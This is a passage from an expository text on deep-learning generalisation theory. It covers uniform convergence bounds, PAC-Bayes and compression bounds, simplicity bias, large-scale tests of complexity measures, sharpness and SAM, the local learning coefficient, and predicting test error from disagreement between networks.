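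They then built a case in which no choice of class can help. In their linear classifier, each input has a few features that reveal its label and far more noise features than there are training examples. The noise is random and symmetric about zero. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the features that reveal the label contribute about 4 points towards the correct answer on any example. The weights on the noise features are sums of the noise in the training examples, so they contain a copy of each training example's own noise, which contributes about 32 more points when that example is classified again. On a new example the noise contributes almost nothing. The classifier is therefore right on the training examples by a margin of about 36 and on nearly all new ones by about 4.

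If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the revealing features and the labels, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is as likely to be drawn for training as the original. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a small fraction of possible training sets, at most a quarter in this theorem, but on each of the others it must hold for every classifier learned from any of them. Ignoring at least one set from every such pair would mean ignoring at least half of all sets, so the bound must apply to both sets in some pair. It must then cover the gap between a classifier's near-zero test error and its 100 per cent error on the reversed set, so it cannot be much below 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that the training method produces, all with tiny test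 errors.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained neural network. They placed points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. Its test error fell as they raised the number of training points from about 4,000 to 65,000. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all of them. The boundary it had learned was roughly right overall but bulged around each training point. They conjecture that deep networks are simple on a large scale and intricate in tiny regions that new data rarely hit.

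Uniform convergence can fail on a linear classifier, even though it is a central tool. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that it is necessary for a class to be learnable in the strict sense, but may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular source of data. The theorem applies only to bounds on the gap in both directions. It does not rule out a bound that only limits how far the test error can exceed the training error, though existing techniques do not readily yield one. It also leaves open what happens when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights.

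### Why no bound is tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it stays close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. They prove that when a class of networks is large compared with the training set, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight.

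A simple version of the argument takes any such bound and builds a learner that picks, among the networks that fit the training data, the one with the lowest bound. When the examples are few and the class of networks is large, every learner has a high error on some source of data. On such a source, this learner's bound must also be high, because the bound is valid. The function that produced the labels fits the training data too, so its bound is at least as high as that of the network the learner picked, even though its true error is zero. Another learner that chose this function would make no errors but still have a poor guarantee.

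Their main theorem shows that such mismatches are common. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of examples that its functions can label in every possible way. If the training set contains at most half that many examples, any estimate of the test error from the training set and the network is off by about an eighth or more for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and data source they consider. Letting the bound also depend on the algorithm only partly solves the problem. If an algorithm learns enough of the parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, no estimate of its error can be accurate to within 0.25 on every source.

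Bounds can still be tight for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data. This fits the six-weight model, in which the same preference of gradient descent gave a small error on one source and a large error on another. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about which published bounds their theorem covers. But if a bound assumes nothing about the data beyond independent sampling, its tightness on photographs must depend on some property of photographs that is not in the proof.

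### Bounds that are not vacuous

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the weighting by a prior from single networks to distributions of networks. A distribution Q might consist of the trained weights with some random noise added to each. The bound limits the average error over Q, and it replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how much Q narrows P down. If the prior spreads a weight evenly over some range, and the network works equally well with that weight anywhere in a given quarter of the range, specifying the weight takes 2 bits instead of 32. The guarantee is therefore better for networks whose outputs hardly change when their weights are disturbed, which researchers call flat solutions.

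Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on MNIST. Wilson notes that the bounds became vacuous when the data were noisy, as they should. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues went further in 2022 by compressing the networks heavily. They proved, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Even for a network with no training errors, the simple formula above gives a bound that low only if the network's description is shorter than about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

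Nagarajan and Kolter doubted that such results explain the networks people train, because the guarantee often applies to a compressed or otherwise altered network. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters and an excellent bound, but no uniform convergence bound can extend that guarantee to the original classifier. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, that their compressibility is informative, and that more recent bounds don't need such drastic compression. This defence is reasonable for image classifiers, but the earliest bounds for language models required compressing the model by more than a factor of 100. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues say this cripples the model's performance in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025).

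Finzi and colleagues' own bound needs much milder compression. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. Finzi and colleagues consider models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. If rounding reduces each weight to 3 bits, the model's description takes 0.15 bits per training token, or roughly 0.1 in the natural-log units of the formula. The bound multiplies this number by 11, giving about 1.2. A correction for tokens to which the model gave almost no probability adds about 0.5, and smaller terms, including the damage done by rounding, bring the total to about 1.8.

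The training loss of a typical model is about 2, so the bound guarantees a loss below about 3.8. A loss of 2 is like choosing evenly among 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 is like choosing among 45, whereas random guessing means choosing among all 50,000. The bound is therefore far from vacuous, but it allows a much larger gap than the one observed, which Finzi and colleagues describe as extremely small. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have published training data and range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and it improved as the models grew. They left out the largest model because its weights did not round properly.

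Their guarantee limits the loss only on fresh tokens that continue passages from the training text, and doesn't by itself cover new documents. These models also have 20 training tokens for every weight, unlike the image networks that had many more weights than examples. The bound still shows that a model with billions of weights can have a useful guarantee, which few people would expect from a simple count of weights.

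Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information the models contained by adding up how far the loss during training exceeded the final loss. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. If the pattern continues, larger models will contain less information per training token, and the guarantee will keep tightening. But they derive this from the observed shape of the training curve, and they admit that the argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

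### Whether a valid bound explains

Wilson answers the last question with the preference for simpler solutions described earlier, which he calls a soft inductive bias because it doesn't rule out any function. His simplest example is a polynomial with a penalty that increases with each power of x. Both y = x and y = x¹⁰ pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but if the penalty doubles with each power, it is 2 for the straight line and 1,024 for the other curve. With this kind of penalty, a polynomial of order 150 described structured data reasonably well and could still fit pure noise exactly. Wilson argues that large networks are similarly biased towards functions with short descriptions, and that the bounds make this bias precise.

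However, the description length in these bounds is only measured, after the network has been trained. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. The theorem also doesn't favour simplicity in any ordinary sense. It holds for every code fixed in advance, including one that gives short descriptions to networks that memorise and long ones to the rest. Ordinary compression programs do produce useful bounds, but this is an empirical fact about trained networks and real data.

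We can apply Woodward's test of intervention to Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. Deleting the noise weights makes the description far shorter and lowers the best available bound from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but the test error stays tiny. In this example, at least, the revealing features keep the error low, rather than the short description. These features contribute as much to the original classifier as to the shortened one.

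A test set is usually better than these bounds for certifying a network's error. By the first formula above, ten thousand test images give the error of a finished network to within about 1.2 percentage points. Gastpar and colleagues call this an after-the-fact measurement that gives little insight, and they want a bound to be a theory that predicts behaviour over a wide range of conditions. Compression bounds partly meet that standard. The 4,000-bit calculation implies that any network, trained by any method, that fits CIFAR-10 perfectly and compresses that far will almost certainly be wrong on fewer than 17 per cent of new images. On the covering-law account, deducing a network's low error from this would count as explaining it. Explaining how training arrives at such networks still requires a different kind of evidence.

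### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), researchers widely believe that the preference comes from the training method itself. If so, gradient descent is one cause of good generalisation, and replacing it with a method without that preference should make test error worse.

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks can generalise without gradient descent. They first confirmed that bad solutions exist by altering the training loss so that gradient descent fitted 11 training examples but failed on five chosen test examples. They then replaced gradient descent with "guess and check", which redraws every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network labels all the training examples correctly. These networks had no training history that could have favoured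 good solutions, yet their performance on new data was competitive with that of networks trained by gradient descent.

The experiment was small because guessing takes so many attempts. Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an early image-recognition network, on two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 2 and 32 training examples, and measured accuracy on 10,000 test examples. If random networks produced every labelling of 32 examples equally often, only one guess in 4.3 billion would fit. On larger samples, they also tried other training methods that don't use gradients, and concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the method. This work led to the volume hypothesis, the proposal that weight settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the data, so almost any method of finding a fit will find one that generalises well.

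Guess and check does badly on the six-weight model. To fit the training data, the first four weights must each equal 1 minus the last weight, while the fifth can take any value because no training example uses it. If we draw the weights between −1 and 1 and keep only settings that fit, the last weight is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the fifth anywhere from −1 to 1. The average test error is then 1/3, compared with 0.02 for gradient descent and 0.5 for the memorising solution. The training method therefore matters a great deal in this model, as Chatterjee and Zielinski's account of shared and private pushes implies. But the model is linear, so each setting of the weights is a different function, whereas many settings of a deep network's weights can compute the same function.

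*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) examines a case between these two, matrix factorisation, in which a learner reconstructs a table of numbers from partial information by writing it as a product of matrices that act as layers. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the layers become wider, and ends up worse than gradient descent. It also proves that guess and check generalises better as layers are added, and experiments agreed. The volume hypothesis therefore cannot hold for wide networks in general. We don't know how far it holds for the networks in everyday use, because nobody can guess the weights of a network that fits 50,000 images.

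### Where a preference for simple functions could come from

Good solutions might outnumber bad ones in a deep network when a smaller network can already explain the data. The larger network can contain a copy of the small one, with the connections leading out of the spare units set to zero. The weights leading into those units then have no effect on the output and can take any value, so a single small solution corresponds to a vast number of large ones. A function that needs every unit of the large network doesn't leave weights free in this way.

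In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) turn this idea into a theorem about networks drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. Earlier proofs for deep networks assumed that each weight could take only a limited set of values, whereas theirs allows any value within a range. A weight that must be exactly zero has no room to vary, so they have to show that the copy still works when all its weights move slightly. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random fitting network of width W and depth D with high probability has a test error at most of the order of wdWD/n. The bound grows with the size of the large network only as WD, although the number of weights in that network grows as W²D.

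Even so, the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data, and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, then wdWD is 300,000. With 50,000 examples the bound is already above 1, before we include constants and logarithms. Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, but if a fraction ε of them is wrong, the guaranteed error is of the order of Wε, which is useless for a wide network unless almost all the labels are right. The theorem gives a mechanism by which networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data could generalise, provided its assumption about the data holds, but it does not establish that gradient descent behaves like random drawing.

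Ard Louis's group at Oxford has studied the same preference by experiment. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Louis drew random weights for small networks whose inputs were seven bits, each 0 or 1. There are 128 such inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions with yes-or-no answers, about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, drawing the same one twice would be very unlikely. But a few simple functions, such as those that give the same answer to nearly every input, came up repeatedly, even though the networks had not been trained. This preference for simple functions is called simplicity bias.

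Chris Mingard, Henry Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis developed the idea in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They treat the frequency with which random weights produce a function as a prior, and combine it with how well functions of each complexity tend to fit the training data. On these small problems, this accurately predicted which functions networks reached when trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of the method, which works on small batches of examples. The number of functions with a description of K bits grows roughly as 2^K, and Mingard and colleagues argue that the probability of random weights producing a given function falls fast enough with K to cancel that growth. This is close to the 2^−K prior that was chosen to complete the proof of the bound, but it describes what networks do before training.

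They also made random networks much less biased towards simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a much wider distribution. This puts a network in what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small changes to the input can change the output drastically. After training, these networks still fitted the examples but generalised worse on simple targets than networks with the ordinary bias. Because the architecture, data and training method stayed the same, this is better evidence of a cause than any correlation between simplicity and test error. The evidence comes from problems with 128 possible inputs, where researchers can list every answer a network gives. For photographs, they have to estimate both the prior and the complexity of a function, and the estimates depend on the approximations they use.

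## Testing complexity measures as predictors of generalisation

A vacuous bound may still help in comparing networks. If one network has a bound of 300 per cent on its error rate and another has a bound of 500 per cent, the theory behind the bound gives a reason to expect the second to do worse on new data, which researchers can check by testing both. The bound then serves as a complexity measure, a number calculated from a network or its training that is supposed to track how well the network generalises. Other complexity measures are based on patterns that researchers noticed in trained networks and have no proof behind them. Researchers can test both kinds in the same way, by using them to predict which of two networks will have the smaller generalisation gap.

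### Scoring a ranking

Suppose we train two deep networks and two shallow ones, using a high learning rate for one of each kind and a low rate for the other. The learning rate sets the size of the steps in gradient descent. Learning rate and depth are both hyperparameters, which are choices that engineers make before training. We then calculate a complexity measure for each network and compare it with the network's generalisation gap in percentage points.

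| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deep | high | 2 | 10 |
| B | deep | low | 1 | 12 |
| C | shallow | high | 4 | 18 |
| D | shallow | low | 3 | 20 |

Four networks make six pairs. In four of them (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), the network with the lower measure also has the smaller gap. In the other two (A and B, C and D), it has the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation (τ) is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed ranking scores −1, and random guessing scores about 0.

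The score of 0.33 overstates how well this measure predicts generalisation. The measure correctly ranks both pairs of networks that differ only in depth (A with C, B with D), for a score of 1, but incorrectly ranks both pairs that differ only in learning rate (A with B, C with D), for a score of −1. The average is 0. The measure captures the effect of depth, which dominates the overall ranking, but does not help predict the effect of learning rate.

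### Ten thousand trained networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, used both kinds of score to compare more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: depth, width, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, optimiser (the version of gradient descent) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They then trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training more than 10,000 networks in total.

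They stopped training each network at the same low training loss. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the ranking. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results.

| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average when one hyperparameter changes | When only depth changes |
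|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Variation in the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.141 |
| A standard PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
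| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |

Sharpness is how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change. The path norm is the square root of a sum over every route from an input to an output, where each route contributes the product of its squared weights. The spectral bound depends mainly on the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input.

In about 77 per cent of pairs, the network with the lower spectral bound had the larger generalisation gap, so the bound predicted worse than chance. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, but the bound grows with each layer that stretches its input. The number of weights also correlated with the gap in the wrong direction, because it too grows with depth. Networks whose weights had moved further from their starting values also tended to generalise better, which is a problem for theorists who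 hoped to explain generalisation by showing that training does not move the weights far.

To judge how good the best scores were, Jiang and colleagues compared them with those of a hypothetical measure equal to each network's true generalisation gap plus a random error of about 2 percentage points. This measure scores 0.714 over all pairs and 0.487 when one hyperparameter changes at a time. Sharpness did slightly better than this on the controlled comparisons and much worse overall. All the networks were fairly small, shared one general design and were trained without data augmentation.

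### Looking for causes among correlations

A measure can correlate with generalisation without affecting it. For example, a higher learning rate might lower both the sharpness and the generalisation gap, even if sharpness has no effect on the gap. To look for such cases, Jiang and colleagues held one or two hyperparameters fixed and calculated how much information a measure still gave about which of two networks had the smaller gap. They expressed this as a fraction of the remaining uncertainty, from 0 for no information to 1 for complete information. They repeated the calculation for every choice of up to two hyperparameters and kept the lowest value, so that a measure could not score well just because it correlated with the learning rate or the depth.

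Sharpness again scored highest, at 0.054. A forecaster who knows the true gap to within about 5 points scores 0.050, and the number of weights scores zero. The spectral bound scored a surprisingly high 0.036 because this calculation ignores the direction of a measure's predictions. A measure that is wrong 77 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right 77 per cent of the time, once we know to reverse its predictions.

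The test cannot establish that a measure is a cause of the generalisation gap. It assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some measure. It also holds at most two hyperparameters fixed, so three or more acting together could still produce a correlation between a measure and the gap. Holding all seven fixed would not help, because there would be no differences left to explain. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out this problem, but its main objection is to averaging.

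### Average and worst-case scores

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory should be judged by its worst predictions within the range it claims to cover. They define an environment as a pair of training settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as two blocks of layers versus three, with the width, learning rate, dataset and number of training examples fixed. Because training involves chance, they trained ten networks with each setting and compared every network from one setting with every network from the other. The sign-error is the fraction of comparisons in which the measure wrongly predicted which network would generalise better, with more weight given to comparisons with clearer differences.

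Which of two measures ranks higher can depend on whether they are judged by their average or worst performance across environments. The table shows two invented measures, P and Q, in five environments.

| Environment | Sign-error of P | Sign-error of Q |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | 0 | 0.3 |
| Higher learning rate | 0 | 0.3 |
| Greater width | 0 | 0.3 |
| Depth from 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Depth from 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
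| **Average** | **0.2** | **0.3** |
| **Worst** | **1** | **0.3** |

P is more accurate than Q on average, but anyone who used it to choose between depths 4 and 5 would always choose wrongly. Q is mediocre in every environment, but it is still right more often than not in each one.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on about 10,000 networks, covering 1,000 combinations of hyperparameters, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure was wrong in all the comparisons in at least one environment. Pooling environments, for instance by combining all the changes from depth 2 to depth 3 whatever the other settings, hid these complete failures for some measures, whose worst scores fell well below 1. These measures included a flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory and the path norm divided by the margin, where the margin is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the highest score among the other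 answers.

Rejecting a measure because it fails in one environment out of many is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues also use the failures to find out where each measure works. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though a few sometimes rose as the training set grew, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found. On CIFAR-10, most measures failed to predict the effect of changes in depth in most environments. On SVHN, however, the path norm ranked networks of different depths with no complete or partial failures. For one PAC-Bayes measure, all the clear failures over depth on SVHN involved very wide networks trained at low learning rates on the smallest training set. A researcher who knows this can use the measure elsewhere with more confidence, much as an engineer uses Newton's laws at low speeds.

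It was hard to test whether complexity measures predict the effect of changing a network's width. Dziugaite and colleagues started with 4,000 environments in which only the width changed, and kept 328 after removing those where the difference in generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Averages that include the removed environments partly reflect noise.

### A competition to predict the gap

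*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest in predicting generalisation, run by researchers at Google and elsewhere. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. They could practise on two collections of networks and see their scores on two more. The final ranking used four other collections, whose networks were trained on pictures of flowers, pets, clothing and the CIFAR-10 classes, and each team had one attempt. The organisers scored entries by a version of the conditional test described above. Test accuracy could differ by as much as 20 points even among networks with the same architecture and regularisation and perfect training accuracy.

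Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma won the competition with an approach they described in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020). It ignores the weights and examines how the network handles images. In one measure, they blend two training images from the same class and check whether the network still assigns the blend to that class. In another, they compare the spread of a layer's outputs within a class with the distance between classes. They also measure margins on altered images instead of the originals.

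The final networks were new to the entrants, so this success was a novel prediction in the sense that matters to realists. What the success explains is less clear. Testing a network on blended images is close to constructing a small test set, and whatever makes a network do well on the blends may also make it do well on new photographs. Natekar and Sharma do suggest something more specific, that if a network has memorised wrong labels, a blend of a wrongly labelled image with a correctly labelled one is likely to fall outside the region the network assigns to the class.

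### Flat and sharp solutions

Sharpness did best in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 1997 that flat solutions, the opposite of sharp ones, generalise better. Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea twenty years later, when they found that training with large batches led to sharper solutions with worse test error. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives an intuitive reason why flatness would help. Changing the weights moves the boundaries between classes. At a flat solution, the training examples stay on the right side when the boundaries move, so the boundaries must pass well clear of them, and probably clear of similar new examples too.

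Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual definitions of sharpness cannot support this explanation. Their argument uses a symmetry of networks with rectifier units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. A very small network of this kind multiplies its input by a weight *a*, applies the rectifier and multiplies the result by a weight *b*. If *a* is made ten times larger and *b* ten times smaller, every output stays the same.

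Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and its only training example is the input 1 with the answer 1. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the answer. The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit the example exactly. Adding 0.1 to b raises the first network's output from 1 to 1.1 and its loss from 0 to 0.005. The same change raises the second network's output from 1 to 2 and its loss from 0 to 0.5, which is a hundred times as large. Sharpness is commonly defined as the greatest curvature of the loss, which is a² + b² for any weights that fit the example. It is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second, and it can be made as large as we like by increasing a and keeping ab = 1. But both networks compute the same function, so they have the same test error.

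This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, since it changes the sharpness and nothing else about the network's behaviour, and it does so without affecting generalisation. Sharpness defined in this way therefore can't be the cause of low test error, although it may still be correlated with the cause. The example also shows why Jiang and colleagues' best measure changes each weight in proportion to its size, since adding 10 per cent to b gives an output of 1.1 in both networks.

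Another way to intervene is to train for flatness. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights, not just at the current one. Zhang and Louis (2025) note in *Position* that SAM usually improves accuracy. This looks like good evidence that flatness helps.

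But SAM changes the course of training, so it may improve accuracy in some way other than by reducing sharpness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer networks and found three situations, depending on the data and the architecture. In the first, the flattest solutions provably generalise. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and so do the solutions that methods like SAM find. In the third, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, but these methods still find ones that generalise well. Flatness alone cannot explain their success in the third situation, because the flattest solutions include ones that generalise badly.

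A failure of SAM would have been equally hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues explain that when penalising a measure during training does not improve test error, ordinary gradient descent may already have been lowering the measure, or the penalty may have made the network harder to train.

Evidence from larger and more varied networks mostly counts against the general rule that flatter networks generalise better. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports tests of definitions of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. Sharper networks had worse test error in some restricted groups, such as residual networks (a standard image-recognition design) trained on CIFAR-10 with a particular combination of augmentations. The correlation disappeared when the groups were combined, and within groups it was much weaker for vision transformers, a newer design.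 Sharpness was therefore informative only when much of the training recipe was fixed. This is the opposite of the problem with the four networks above, where a measure looked good overall because it tracked one hyperparameter.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that how sharp a solution should be depends on the function it has to compute. On artificial two-class problems, they found that fitting a tighter boundary between the classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, keep flatness but measure it by roughly how many directions the loss curves in, rather than how strongly it curves. In the two-weight network this number is one at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), since the loss stays at zero along the line of settings that fit. They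 prove that their measure gives the generalisation gap for very large training sets, provided that the network's confidence matches its accuracy and that its errors and confidence are unrelated to how its output responds to changes in the weights. The second condition is hard to check from a network's performance.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s, provides a related measure for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. This measure, the learning coefficient λ, describes how fast the volume of low-loss settings shrinks as the permitted loss falls. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, cutting the permitted loss by a factor of 100 cuts the permitted range of w by a factor of 10. The volume is therefore proportional to the permitted loss to the power 1/2, and λ is that exponent.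 With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the same cut shrinks the area by a factor of 100, so λ is 1. If the loss does not depend on w₂, λ is 1/2 again.

An ordinary statistical model with d weights has λ = d/2. A deep network can have a much lower value, because many changes to its weights have little or no effect. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling also leaves the coefficient unchanged. The band of weights that nearly fit is narrower around (10, 0.1) than around (1, 1), but dividing the permitted loss by 100 makes both bands ten times narrower, so λ is 1/2 for both.

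Watanabe proved that for a learner that averages over all settings of the weights according to Bayes' rule, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n when the number of examples n is large. With λ = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the excess loss would be about 0.02. The theorem therefore relates the measure λ to the size of the excess loss, not just to a ranking. But it does not cover gradient descent, which ends at one setting of the weights instead of averaging over all of them.

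In 2023 Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and others proposed a local version of the learning coefficient for the neighbourhood of one trained network. They estimate it by moving the weights in random steps near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. The estimate depends on the size of the steps and how tightly the weights are tied to their starting point. Lau and colleagues showed that it can be accurate by checking it on deep linear networks, for which the exact values are known. To test whether the coefficient predicts test error, researchers would need to vary the optimiser, depth and data and compare how networks rank on each, as Jiang and colleagues did for other measures.

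### Measures that change when the network does not

Zhang and Louis propose that every new measure should be tested in this way, and that it should also stay the same when a network's performance does. They trained a large residual network on between 100 and 50,000 examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as they added data. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

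The path norm was one of the better measures in Jiang and colleagues' study, but its score depended heavily on what was varied between networks. It scored 0.934 when only the depth changed, 0.153 when only the optimiser changed and 0.049 when only the learning rate changed.

A standard PAC-Bayes measure varied much less when the optimiser changed, but it failed to reflect differences between datasets. Its values were almost the same for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the network made far more errors on CIFAR-10 and improved more slowly with extra data. Jiang and colleagues had ranked networks within one dataset at a time, so they couldn't have detected this.

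Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The term for the network's complexity barely changed as the training set grew, for both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Most of the bound came from training errors that the compressed network makes but the original does not. On this evidence, the bound is tight largely because the compression works well, and we can learn less from it about the original network than its tightness suggests.

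Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, because optimisers affect which function a network learns, but they argue that the measure should then change with the test error. They also prove that in networks with normalisation layers, which cancel out the overall scale of the weights, one can raise the learning rate exponentially and adjust the weight decay so that the network computes exactly the same function at every step as in ordinary training. Under this schedule the weights can grow without limit, and any measure that depends on their size grows with them.

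A measure can also be steady under changes of optimiser and still fail to predict generalisation. Measures that count weights are steady because training does not alter the count, but they ranked networks the wrong way round in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests was a PAC-Bayes bound that Louis helped to develop. It depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data, which is close to the prior that Mingard and colleagues used. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the rate at which error fell with more data. But researchers calculate it from the architecture and the data alone, using a Gaussian process that approximates an infinitely wide version of the network. Its value therefore does not depend on the network's actual width, optimiser, learning rate or batch size, or on any change during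 training in how the network represents its inputs. Of the seven hyperparameters that Jiang and colleagues varied, only depth could affect it.

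## Predicting test error from disagreement and from weights alone

Most complexity measures come from a theory of why networks generalise, so a measure that fails counts against the theory behind it. But for some of the most accurate predictors, researchers found the regularity first and looked for a derivation afterwards, as Planck did with his radiation formula. One such predictor is how often two trained networks give different answers. Others summarise a network's weights and don't require running the network.

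### Two networks and ten photographs

Suppose two networks sort ten photographs into cats and dogs, and each gets four wrong. If they make the same four mistakes, they agree on every photograph. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on eight. If they share exactly two mistakes, they disagree on four, which is also the number of errors each one makes. There is no obvious reason to expect real networks to behave like this last pair, but if they did, we could measure their error by counting disagreements, which takes no labels.

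Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate samples from the same source do behave this way. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained both networks on the same examples and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The disagreement rate fell only slightly below the error, although the second network would be expected to repeat most of the first one's mistakes and so disagree with it much less often. The table gives averages in per cent for 100 residual networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

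| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training examples | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the examples | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Disagreement also tracked how test error changed with width, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. Its Kendall correlation with test error was generally above 0.85, but dropped to about 0.6 among networks that all used augmentation, or all did without it, so part of the high correlation came from the large effect of augmentation. Disagreement matched test error less closely for fully connected networks trained on the full set of MNIST digits, but the match was close again when Jiang and colleagues cut the training set to 2,000 examples.

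### Calibration

Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks disagree more often than they err on many images and less often on many others, and that these differences cancel over the whole test set. This rules out the simplest explanation for why the two rates match, which is that every image is either easy, so that all networks get it right, or hard, so that they all guess at random. With ten classes, a guessing network is wrong nine times in ten, and two guessing networks differ nine times in ten, so under that explanation the two rates would match on every image.

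Jiang and colleagues trace the cancellation to calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. We can treat a large collection of networks as a forecaster too. If 80 per cent of them label a photograph "cat", the collection's forecast is an 80 per cent chance that the photograph shows a cat.

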